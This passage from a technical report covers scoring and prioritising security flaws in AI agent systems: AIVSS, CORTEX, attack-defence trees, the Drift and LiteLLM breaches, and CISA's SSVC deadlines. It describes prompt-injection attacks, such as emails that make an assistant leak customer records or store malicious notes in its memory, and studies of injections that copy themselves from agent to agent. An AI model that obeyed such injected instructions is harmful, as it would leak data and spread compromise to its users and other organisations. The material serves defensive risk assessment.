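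The objection about expertise is stronger than the one about releases. Most of the ten ratings depend on how the company has set up its agent, and a new release rarely changes whether, for example, the agent can email strangers. The arithmetic takes about a minute, so a team could rescore when it changes the agent's tools, accounts or memory, and check release notes for new capabilities.

Westcott also says that AIVSS needs a published CVE, which seems to be a misreading. The formula needs a CVSS 4.0 base score, which a team can work out for itself, as OWASP does for its ten invented cases. Unlike EPSS, AIVSS can therefore score the company's email, knowledge-base and long-chat flaws.

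### Evidence that the scores are right

In December 2025, OWASP asked the project's contributors which of the ten risks were most severe. They ranked access control violations highest, followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of goals and instructions. Untraceable agents and cascading failures, in which one agent's failure causes others, ranked lowest on average.

The survey rankings and the AIVSS scores for the ten worked cases differ in places. Goal manipulation is near the top of the survey but has the lowest AIVSS score, while cascading failures are near the bottom but score 9.4. These differences aren't quite contradictions, because the contributors ranked whole categories, while each case describes one attack, and OWASP chose a mild example of goal manipulation. But they mean the survey offers little support for the scores.

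OWASP calls the survey an external validation signal, but this overstates its independence because the respondents had helped with the project. The average ratings were close together, spanning at most 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as interdependent and using a weighted score, although version 0.8 does not weight its factors. Averages can also end up close together because the experts disagreed with one another.

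*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. It lists 48 threats, scores them with AIVSS version 0.5, and tests with eight raters whether independent experts would arrive at the same score bands.

Such agreement depends on clear rules. Aviv and colleagues counted non-determinism only when a language model's decision helped the attack succeed, and self-modification only when the agent could change things like its own code, prompts or settings while running. A team that adopts AIVSS should copy both rules. Even so, agreement on these bands would be weak evidence that raters can distinguish threats. Only eight of the 48 threats reached High under any set-up of the protocol, and when most threats fall in the lower bands, raters will often agree by chance.

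Findings about version 0.5 also may not hold for version 0.8, because the formula has changed. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then applied the two multipliers. One of the threats Aviv and colleagues scored, in which an attacker feeds a shopping agent misleading information before the customer's authorisation is signed, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5:

| Version | Calculation | Score |
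|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 | 7.2, High |
| 0.8 | 8.3 + (10 − 8.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 | 9.4, Critical |

Under the old formula, a severe flaw in a simple agent could score below its CVSS score even with no mitigation. Version 0.8 fixed that, but it also pushed most scores towards the top. If nearly every threat is rated Critical, raters will agree on the band more often, but their agreement will help less in deciding which threat to fix.

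Agreement also doesn't show that the scores are right, since eight people can apply the same bad formula consistently. Testing whether AIVSS predicts harm would require scores assigned before any attack, both for flaws that attackers later exploited and for flaws they didn't. No such test appears to have been published. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) could be a starting point. It has 451 records within the scope of OWASP's separate list of ten risks for agents, but it classifies them by how the failure happened and does not rate their severity. It also includes research demonstrations, so it cannot show how often attackers cause harm.

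### CORTEX and a scale based on actions

Other AI risk scores use different information. CORTEX (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) covers AI failures in general, including bad medical or lending decisions that involve no attacker. It draws on more than 1,200 incidents, mostly from the public AI Incident Database, and sorts the failures into 29 groups.

CORTEX multiplies likelihood by impact and applies an exponential function that reflects an aversion to large losses. It then adjusts the result for the sensitivity of the setting, the regulatory tier, the technical exposure, the deployment environment, and the risk that remains after mitigation. It also combines the evidence statistically and recalculates the score many times with varied inputs to show how much the score could change and how bad rare outcomes might be.

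Unlike AIVSS, CORTEX includes likelihood from the start, and its range of possible scores shows uncertainty better than a single decimal would. But someone still has to estimate the likelihood, and running a simulation thousands of times cannot correct a bad estimate. The regulatory tier is also an odd input for a security team, because a stricter legal category may mean a larger fine for the company but does not make a flaw more damaging. Using past incidents to help define the groups of failures does not test whether a high score predicts harm.

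*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) takes a more direct approach and grades what an agent did when attacked, on a scale from 0 to 6. The agent's worst action determines the level. At level 0, the agent refuses the attacker's instruction or simply does the user's task. At level 1, it tries to obey the attacker but a defence blocks the tool. Creating a private draft is level 2, permanently deleting a file is level 3, and giving an outsider lasting access to a file is level 5. At level 6, the agent takes a series of increasingly serious actions, such as sending data out by email and then deleting the record of it.

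| Scheme | Inputs | Formula | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | CVSS score, ten ratings of the agent, exploit status, mitigations | Raises CVSS towards 10, then multiplies for mitigations | Contributor survey, and a study of rater agreement on an earlier version |
| CORTEX | Likelihood, impact, five modifiers | Adjusts likelihood × impact, then simulates variation | Groups of failures based on past incidents |
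| Action scale | Logs of an agent's actions under attack | Takes the level of the worst action | Trials in a test environment, with AI judges as a check |

Fixed rules assign the level from the logs, so two assessors with the same logs should get the same result. A panel of AI models mostly reproduced the order of the levels, but tended to miss chains in which each step made things worse. In AgentDojo, a standard test environment for attacks on agents, the scale also showed that one defence with a reported attack success rate of zero still let the agent leak information outside its proper scope.

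The scale covers only attacks that somebody has tried, and its levels reflect the kind of action more than the amount of damage. Emailing one customer's address to an outsider would seem to get the same level as emailing the whole database. The scale would still help the company with the email flaw check whether limiting the assistant's tools works. Testers could send the assistant the same malicious emails before and after the change, then compare the worst action each time. An AIVSS score would fall as soon as the assessor changed the rating for tools, whether or not the restriction worked.

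## Tracing how a compromise spreads

To find out which systems an attacker could reach through a flaw, and by what route, a team has to map what each part of the AI system can do to the others. CVSS's subsequent-system metrics and AIVSS's multi-agent factor don't provide this information.

### Mapping the email flaw

The team lists the components around the flaw and notes what each one can read, write and trigger. For the hypothetical company's email flaw, the list might be:

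| Component | What it can read or contains | What it can write or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Email from anyone | Starts the assistant when a message arrives |
| Assistant | The mailbox, customer records, the knowledge base and its own memory | Sends email to any address and saves notes in its memory |
| Assistant's memory | Notes from earlier conversations | Influences later replies to other customers |
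| Customer records | Orders, addresses and past support requests | Nothing by itself |
| Knowledge base | Company policies and manuals | Influences replies |
| Outgoing mail | Whatever the assistant writes | May start software at the recipient's end |

The team then marks the outcomes it cares about. Here, these are an outsider getting customer records, customers getting false information, and an attacker getting into another organisation's systems. Finally, it looks for paths from the mailbox to each outcome:

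- mailbox → assistant → customer records → outgoing mail → attacker
- mailbox → assistant → memory → later replies → other customers
- mailbox → assistant → customer records → outgoing mail → attacker → a password that a customer once pasted into a support request → that customer's own systems
- mailbox → assistant → outgoing mail → a business customer's AI assistant

The flaw's severity score of 8.7 reflects only the direct leak of records. The path through the assistant's memory complicates the clean-up, because deleting the malicious email would not delete a note the assistant had already saved. Stopping the assistant from emailing records to outsiders would cut both paths through the customer records, which makes this fix worth more than one that cuts a single path. The other two paths would remain open.

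The map also rules out some paths. The assistant can read the knowledge base but not edit it, so an attacker cannot use a malicious email to plant a false refund policy there. The team should test this by logging in with the assistant's account and trying to edit a page, because accounts often have more access than their designers intended.

### Attack graphs and attack-defence trees

Security engineers use formal diagrams to trace how a compromise spreads. An attack graph shows the positions an attacker can hold and the actions that lead from one to the next. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and splits it into the steps that would achieve it. An attack-defence tree also shows which defences hinder which steps.

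*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies attack-defence trees to the design of a medical assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up health records and uses outside tools such as translators. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose trees over attack graphs because graphs need details, such as network access rules, that a team often lacks until late in development.

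They drew one tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical care, leaking health records, and blocking access to them. Each path has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, followed by an execution step that uses it. For each step, they found a similar published CVE and borrowed its exploitability score from CVSS 3.1, which runs up to about 3.9. They combined the scores as follows:

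- If any one of several steps is enough, the easiest step sets the score.
- If the attacker needs all the steps, in any order or in a fixed one, the hardest step sets the score.

They added the impact once, at the goal, so that a path with many steps would not count the same harm repeatedly.

Their prompt injection path begins with five ways to control what reaches the model. The easiest is taking over a user's computer, which scores 3.89. Writing a malicious prompt also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding 3.60 for the impact gives 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5. They then recalculated the score with different defences:

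| Defences | Path score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| Protect users' computers | 6.5 |
| Add guardrails that make malicious prompts less reliable | 5.9 |
| Protect all five ways in | 5.3 |
| Protect all five ways in and have a person approve high-impact actions | 5.3 |

Protecting only users' computers helps little, because the attacker can use the next easiest way in. Human approval does not lower the final score, because getting in is already at least as hard as the step that approval protects.

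The company's email flaw would give a different result. Anyone can email the assistant, so the company cannot make it much harder for an attacker to get in. Under the same rules, guardrails would lower the score to 5.9, and human approval would lower it further, to 5.3.

The scores rank paths poorly, since 13 of the 15 paths scored 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their modelling choices and recommend using the scores mainly to compare defences. That is reasonable, but it weakens their suggestion that scoring whole paths would solve the problem Mansour Bahar and Wazan found, which is that CVSS scores barely differed between individual attacks on language models.

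The rules for combining scores also have flaws. If an attack needs three independent steps that each work half the time, it succeeds only 12.5% of the time, yet it gets the same score as an attack with one such step. Another rule treats the execution step as complex if at least half of the preconditions are complex, although an attacker would choose an easy one. For a list as short as the company's, drawing the paths is probably more useful than scoring them.

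### Four routes between components

An attacker can get from one component to another by four routes:

- **Inherited permissions:** whoever controls a component can use its accounts, and everything those accounts can open.
- **Shared data or memory:** one component stores something malicious, and another reads it later.
- **Messages between agents:** one agent passes on instructions that another obeys.
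- **Shared suppliers or models:** components that never communicate are compromised together because they depend on the same thing.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a research survey, finds that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads. Shared memory also makes the damage much harder to undo. Real compromises often spread through a combination of routes, as in the following two cases.

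### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, which let it use Salesforce on a company's behalf without a password.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the attacker used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

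According to Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open other systems. On 9 August the attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, using tokens for a separate product called Drift Email.

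Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not indicate that anyone had stolen the tokens. Customers who followed it would have had no reason to check their support cases for passwords.

Google published its warning on 26 August. At first, based on information from Salesloft, it reported that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later, after confirming the Drift Email thefts, Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

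By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the total at up to 700 customers.

The attacker did not need to trick the chatbot in any of these accounts. The theft also did not involve a vulnerability in Salesforce's platform, so a company could not have found this risk by ranking its Salesforce flaws by CVSS or EPSS. A map of permissions would have shown that a chat tool on the company's website could export its customer records.

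Some companies had already limited their exposure. Sophos used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data, and its Secureworks business had stopped using Drift in April (Sophos, 2025). Separation from Drift also seems to have protected Salesloft's main application, where Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance.

### A compromised AI library

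LiteLLM is a free library that connects applications to AI services. In March 2026, attackers compromised it through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Akamai, a cloud and security company, traces the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had stolen an access token for Trivy. On 19 March, TeamPCP used the token to insert malicious code into Trivy's tool for automated builds, exposing the passwords and keys of projects that ran the tool.

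LiteLLM was one of those projects. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) identify three mistakes their own company made. Every step of LiteLLM's build process ran in the same environment, that environment held long-lived keys for publishing new versions, and the process did not specify which version of Trivy to use.

On 24 March the attackers used the keys to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. These versions searched each machine that installed them for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent what they found to the attackers.

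LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two download counts imply fairly similar rates, about 800 and 1,000 a minute, so the sources disagree mostly about how long the packages were available. Neither count gives the number of victims, because one company's automated builds may download a package many times.

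Companies could also install LiteLLM without choosing it, because other packages depended on it. The analysis Willison cites found 2,337 such packages, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases.

Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not answer questions about the claim. There were also unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed its customers' AI projects. Meta then paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

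This kind of attack can keep spreading because keys stolen from one developer let the attackers compromise another package. Pinning each package to an exact version stops the spread. LiteLLM's official ready-made server image used pinned versions, so the attack did not affect customers who ran it.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which a company waits, say, three days before installing any new release. That wait would have avoided both malicious versions. But it would also delay the patch for the company's model server, so the team should exempt security updates after checking that they are genuine.

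### Why shared components make failures correlated

Suppose the company runs three assistants, and each has a 10% chance of being compromised in a given month. If the risks are independent, the chance that attackers compromise all three that month is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if the assistants use the same model, a malicious prompt that works on one will probably work on the others.

| How much of each assistant's risk is shared | Chance of at least one compromise | Chance that all three are compromised |
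|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Half | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| All | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Sharing a model lowers the chance that at least one of the three assistants is compromised, but greatly raises the chance that all three are compromised together. Even if only half of the risk is shared, the chance of all three being compromised is about 50 times the estimate that assumes independent risks.

Teams can make the same mistake with layers of defence. If a filter misses 10% of malicious emails and the assistant would obey 10% of malicious emails, 1% will succeed if the two failures are independent. But if the filter and the assistant use the same model, they may fail on the same emails, and the true figure could be close to 10%. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats independence only as a baseline, because shared prompts, common model versions and simultaneous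 heavy loads can make failures happen together.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) shows how much damage correlated behaviour can do even when an attacker compromises no agents. The researchers gave three models simulated shareholdings and a false headline about a regulatory investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

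The researchers then simulated a market with many such agents, each managing 300 shares, and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. Assessing only one agent would have shown a small loss for one investor.

Using different models helps against some attacks. When the researchers replayed a false news tweet from 2013 with one name changed, DeepSeek and Gemini sold almost every time, while Luna almost always held its shares and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. But all three sold every time in response to a fake company press release from 2000. The safest approach is therefore to add a check outside the models, such as requiring a second source before an agent acts on news.

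### A simple model of spread

An attack that copies itself from agent to agent can spread like a disease. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise:

*R* = number of agents it reaches × chance of success with each

If *R* is above 1, spread can continue. If it is below 1, the attack eventually dies out, and the average total, including the first agent, is

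1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

| Agents reached | Chance of success | *R* | Average total compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | No limit in this model |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Individual outbreaks vary widely around these averages. When *R* is 0.9, about a third of attacks stop at the first agent, while a few compromise far more than ten. Even when *R* is 1.5, about a third of attacks die out by chance. So a team that tests an attack once and sees it die out can't conclude that its agents are safe.

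The model assumes that every attempt is independent, all agents are alike, each contact is with a new agent, the attack stays equally effective as it spreads, and nobody intervenes. These assumptions can fail in either direction:

- In a small network, compromised agents soon start contacting each other, so the model overestimates spread. A company with six agents cannot lose ten.
- When agents share a model, the average chance of success can hide a dangerous attack. Suppose half of all malicious prompts work 60% of the time and the rest never work. With three contacts, the average *R* is 0.9, but *R* for the prompts that do work is 1.8.
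- When agents differ, spread between groups matters as well as spread within them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the last problem with invented numbers for two kinds of agent, networked and more isolated:

| Compromised agent | New networked agents compromised | New isolated agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
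| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within either group alone, the attack would die out. Together, the groups reinfect each other, and the overall reproduction number is about 1.09.

### Experiments with groups of agents

*AgentWorm* (2026) measured how often an attack passed from one agent to another through channels such as group messages. The success rate was 40% for agents using Kimi-K2.5 and 84% for those using MiniMax-M2.5. If each agent has five contacts, the reproduction numbers (the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise) are 2.0 and 4.2. The number of contacts matters as much as the success rate. With two contacts, the reproduction number for Kimi-K2.5 would be 0.8.

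The paper also projected that if operators cleaned up half of the compromised agents in each cycle but attackers could compromise them again, 37% to 58% of agents would still be compromised in the long run, depending on the model. Under the same equations, ending the outbreak would require cleaning up more than 67% of compromised agents per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 81% for MiniMax-M2.5. Cleaning agents without closing the route between them is therefore unlikely to end an outbreak.

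*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested how an attack spreads between personal assistants that had separate memories and could not communicate directly. The assistants' simulated users exchanged files. An assistant that read a malicious file could save the instructions in its memory and later add them to a file for someone else. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60 to 80% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna and passed through up to eight steps.

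These results show what a determined attacker could achieve under favourable conditions. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, and the assistants sent their files to an outside service that restored the malicious instructions. Without that service, the instructions degraded as assistants summarised and paraphrased them, so strict limits on outside connections would block the version of the attack that spread widely.

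The researchers also varied how busy the simulated groups were. An assistant received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants in the quietest groups and 4.6 in the busiest. Under the simple model, an attack would need to succeed with roughly 83% of files to sustain itself in the quietest groups, but 22% in the busiest.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* summarises a 2025 experiment that is closer to the company's email flaw. Cohen and colleagues spread self-copying instructions between assistants that automatically stored incoming email and retrieved it when writing new messages. However, such attacks do not always spread. In a 2026 experiment by Wu and colleagues, an attack carried by social media posts did not reach a second hop.

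*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested whether a mathematical model could reproduce the spread of information among five agents over five rounds. It tracked a random codeword through agents connected in a star, a chain or a complete network, with 20 trials for each, and found that the model fitted the codeword's spread. A harmless codeword is useful for studying the effect of network shape, but agents have no reason to resist it, so its spread is weak evidence of how often a real attack would succeed.

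### How far to trace

Most systems connect to most others, at least indirectly, so a team can stop following a path once further tracing would not change its response. For the email flaw, the direct leak of customer records is reason enough to act. The team should still check the assistant's memory, because that affects the clean-up, but it does not need to work out what every customer's systems might do with a malicious reply.

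The team can also stop tracing a path when it reaches a barrier it has tested, such as an account that lacks access or a package pinned to a safe version. An assumed barrier is not enough, because the assumption may be wrong. For example, the early advice that the Drift theft affected only customers with a Salesforce connection was revised after two days.

Low probability is a less reliable reason to stop tracing. Five independent steps that each work 30% of the time will all work only about 0.2% of the time, but one stolen key can make several steps almost certain, as Drift's tokens did.

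A compromise is much harder to trace outside the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that one can arrive from another organisation's agent by a route the company can neither see nor control. In a survey for Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, although only 18 people took part.

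By default, the team should trace every path inside the company and one step outside it in each direction. For each outside connection, it should record what data and keys the other party holds and whom to contact if something goes wrong. The team should trace further only where a path might lead back into the company, such as when a supplier holds a key to the company's records.

| Flaw | What to trace | When to stop |
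|---|---|---|
| 1. Model server | Everything the assistant's accounts can open | When every such account has a tested limit |
| 2. Email | Customer records, memory and outgoing mail | At the recipients, after noting whom to warn |
| 3. Knowledge base | Replies and memory notes based on the false documents | When the team has corrected or deleted them |
| 4. Long chat | Staff decisions that rely on the assistant's answers | At decisions that someone checks independently |
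| 5. Test machine | Passwords and keys stored in the workflow tool | When the team has confirmed that none work on live systems |

Tracing could change the ranking most for the test machine, because its workflow tool may, like Drift, hold keys to other services. The company estimated an 80% chance that somebody takes over the machine, with an expected loss of $16,000. Suppose the tool holds a working key to the customer records, and one intruder in five finds and uses it, causing the same $2 million loss as the email flaw. That adds

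0.8 × 0.2 × $2,000,000 = $320,000

The test machine's expected loss would rise to $336,000, well above the $200,000 for the email flaw. The team could rule this out by checking which keys the tool stores and canceling any that work.

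## Turning the facts into a deadline

The company's team now has severity scores, some evidence about exploitation and a map of where each compromise could spread, but it still has no deadlines for the fixes. Setting them by severity score, for instance by fixing everything critical within a week, would put the model server, which has no known exploit, ahead of the test machine, whose flaw attackers already use.

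### Why SSVC gives an action

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) uses a decision tree instead of a score. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, choosing from a short list of permitted answers each time, and follows the matching branches to an action, such as deferring the fix or making it immediately. The method began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, and Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) set out version 2 there in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*.

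"Stakeholder-specific" means that the tree depends on who is deciding. For the flaw in the model server, the vendor decides how soon to write a patch, the company decides how soon to install it, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC decides whether to publicise the flaw. These decisions need different facts. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors' trees include the effect on customers, while the trees for organisations that run the software include exposure and the effect on the business.

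Spring and colleagues argue that decisions are not numbers, and that converting numbers into decisions causes trouble near the boundaries. The conversion is easy when a child has a temperature of 40.5°C and the parent goes to the hospital. But CVSS scores are meant to be accurate only to within about half a point, so a flaw scored 8.9 has roughly a 60% chance of being high and a 40% chance of being critical. By the same calculation, the email flaw, scored 8.7, has about a 27% chance of being critical. A policy that gives critical flaws a week and high ones a month would ignore that uncertainty.

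They also think numbers are most useful when data are available and people agree on how to measure, and in 2021 they believed vulnerability management met neither condition. EPSS has since weakened that argument for flaws with CVEs, but the argument still holds for the email flaw, which no outside database covers.

A tree is also easy to check. If a manager asks why a flaw has a three-day deadline, the analyst can show the answers that led to it, and the manager can dispute any of them. But the boundary problem remains, because an analyst who is unsure whether an attack is automatable still has to answer yes or no. Spring and colleagues present their trees as adequate rather than optimal, and as hypotheses that need testing.

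### Sixteen cases and five outcomes

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to use a tree of this kind. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, asks four questions:

- Is the vulnerable asset publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the asset, or only partial control?

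CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether its own asset is exposed. The answers to the four yes-or-no questions can combine in sixteen ways. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists them all, and the table condenses that list.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
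|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensic triage |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days + forensic triage |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the asset. Any flaw with a KEV listing has a deadline of 14 days or less. Flaws that are neither listed nor exposed (the top row) get at least 60 days, and the degree of control doesn't change their deadline, so analysts can skip that question for them.

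Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker has already got in, which matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. The directive requires it when a flaw is in the KEV catalog, gives total control, and is either exposed or automatable. Published summaries often get this wrong. Tenable extends the requirement to every listed flaw that gives total control, but a flaw that is neither exposed nor automatable has a 14-day deadline and requires no triage. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, describes only the case in which all four conditions hold and omits the two others that require triage.

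CISA's guidance also gives a timetable for the triage, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises. The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog:

- Within 2 hours, the agency works out whether it is affected and calls in its response team.
- Between 2 and 24 hours, it saves evidence that would disappear if someone switched the machine off, then installs critical patches.
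- Between 6 and 24 hours, it starts to contain the affected systems.
- Between 24 and 48 hours, it looks for signs of unauthorised access, movement to other systems and stolen data.
- Between 48 and 72 hours, it writes a report and decides whether to escalate.

Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August 2026 and must start following the deadlines by 7 December. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, is imposing matching rules on cloud providers from the same date. Providers that need more time can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

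The directive doesn't bind private companies, but CISA (2026) recommends its approach to any organisation. Lawyers at Wiley Rein call the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worry that people will mistake them for a schedule that everyone should follow. They also point out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't listed, or flaws that have no patch. The second omission is more serious for AI systems, because no patch fully prevents prompt injection.

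### The five flaws under the directive

The table applies the directive to the hypothetical company, assuming that CISA has listed the flaw in the AI workflow tool on the test machine.

| Flaw | CVSS | In KEV | Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Test machine | 8.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days + forensic triage |
| 2. Email | 8.7 | No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
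| 1. Model server | 9.3 | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| 4. Long chat | 2.1 | No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| 3. Knowledge base | 5.8 | No | No | No | Partial | Next upgrade |

This order is quite different from the CVSS order. The model server falls from first place to a tie for third, the email flaw and the test machine are no longer tied, and the long chat now ranks above the knowledge base. The first two changes are improvements, because it makes sense to deal with a flaw that attackers are using before one they can reach only after breaking in.

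The deadlines at the bottom of the list are less convincing. A flaw that gives an intruder total control of the model server gets the same 60 days as one that lets a customer persuade the assistant to give a wrong answer. The flaw in the knowledge base may go unfixed indefinitely, because a company wiki might go years without a major upgrade, so the company should set its own date for fixing it. The tree tends to give insider threats its longest deadlines because an employee's legitimate access doesn't make an asset publicly exposed.

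For the model server, the team can estimate what 60 days of waiting would cost. Suppose its EPSS score, which covers 30 days, is 2%. If the score stays the same, the chance over 60 days is

1 − (1 − 0.02)² = 4%

An attacker would also have to target this company and get inside its network first. A sixty-day deadline therefore seems reasonable, as long as someone watches for news of an exploit.

The deadlines for the email, knowledge-base and long-chat flaws are only analogies. The directive works from CVEs, and these flaws have none, so CISA will never publish answers for them. The team has to answer all the questions itself, and its answers for the email flaw make an enormous difference:

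| Reading of the email flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days |
| Exposed, not automatable, total control | 14 days |
| Exposed, automatable, partial control | 14 days |
| Exposed, not automatable, partial control | 60 days |
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next upgrade |

Exposure is the easiest answer to get wrong. CERT/CC defines a publicly exposed asset as one that untrusted people can access through a public network. For AI systems, the sensible test is whether a stranger's text can reach the model, including through mail, web pages and shared documents. The company's assistant meets this test because anyone can send it an email, and it acts on what it reads. A strict reader of the definition could still call it unexposed because nobody on the internet can log in to it, and so put off dealing with the leak of customer records until the next upgrade.

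It is harder to settle whether the attack is automatable. An attack counts as automatable only if the attacker can automate reconnaissance, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. Sending thousands of emails is easy to automate, but a person may still have to find out that this company has such an assistant and which wording works on it, so the table lists the attack as not automatable. That may change, since AI agents can increasingly do this work. FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that an exploit is automatable unless they have evidence to the contrary. Under that rule, the deadline would be 3 days for the email flaw, 14 days for the long chat and 60 days for the knowledge base, which would otherwise wait for an upgrade.

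The degree of control is debatable too. Total control includes disclosing all information on the vulnerable system, which fits an assistant that sends out every record it can read. But CERT/CC's definition counts an attack as partial if its chance of gaining total control is low enough to matter. Unlike CVSS, the tree therefore has a place for unreliable prompt injections. A team should judge the degree of control by the chance of success over many attempts, not one.

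The email flaw has no patch to install, so the team should stop the leak another way within the 14 days. FedRAMP lets cloud providers reduce a flaw's exposure or make it impossible to exploit automatically, instead of removing it completely.

Switching off the test machine this afternoon would stop further attacks, but it would also erase anything an intruder left in its memory. The team should cut the machine's connections and save its memory before shutting it down. Taking it off the internet wouldn't extend the deadline, because a listed flaw that is automatable and gives an attacker total control has a three-day deadline, with triage, whether or not the asset is exposed.

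### What the asset is for

Under the directive, an asset's deadline doesn't depend on what the asset does or what relies on it. A server that publishes the canteen menu and one that pays pensions get the same deadline if the answers to the directive's questions are the same for both. At the company, a test machine without live data gets the most urgent deadline on the list, although its expected loss was originally only $16,000, compared with $200,000 for the email flaw.

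The urgency may be right in this case, for a reason that isn't part of the tree. If the workflow tool holds a working key to the customer records, the test machine becomes the bigger risk, and forensic triage is a good way to find out whether someone has taken that key. The same three days of work would protect very little on a machine that holds no keys.

CISA's earlier SSVC tree, from 2022, does ask about importance. Koscinski and colleagues describe its four questions. Three cover exploitation, automation and technical impact, much as in the directive, although exploitation has three possible answers: none, a public demonstration or well-known method, and active attacks. The fourth combines two judgements:

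- **Mission:** whether the asset's role in the organisation's essential work is minimal, supporting or essential.
- **Public well-being:** whether the harm to people would be minimal, material or irreversible.

The combined answer is high if the role is essential or the harm is irreversible, low if both answers are minimal, and medium otherwise. The tree then leads to one of four outcomes. Track and Track\* both mean fixing the flaw within the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for Track\*. Attend means fixing it sooner and telling supervisors. Act means fixing it as soon as possible and telling the organisation's leaders.

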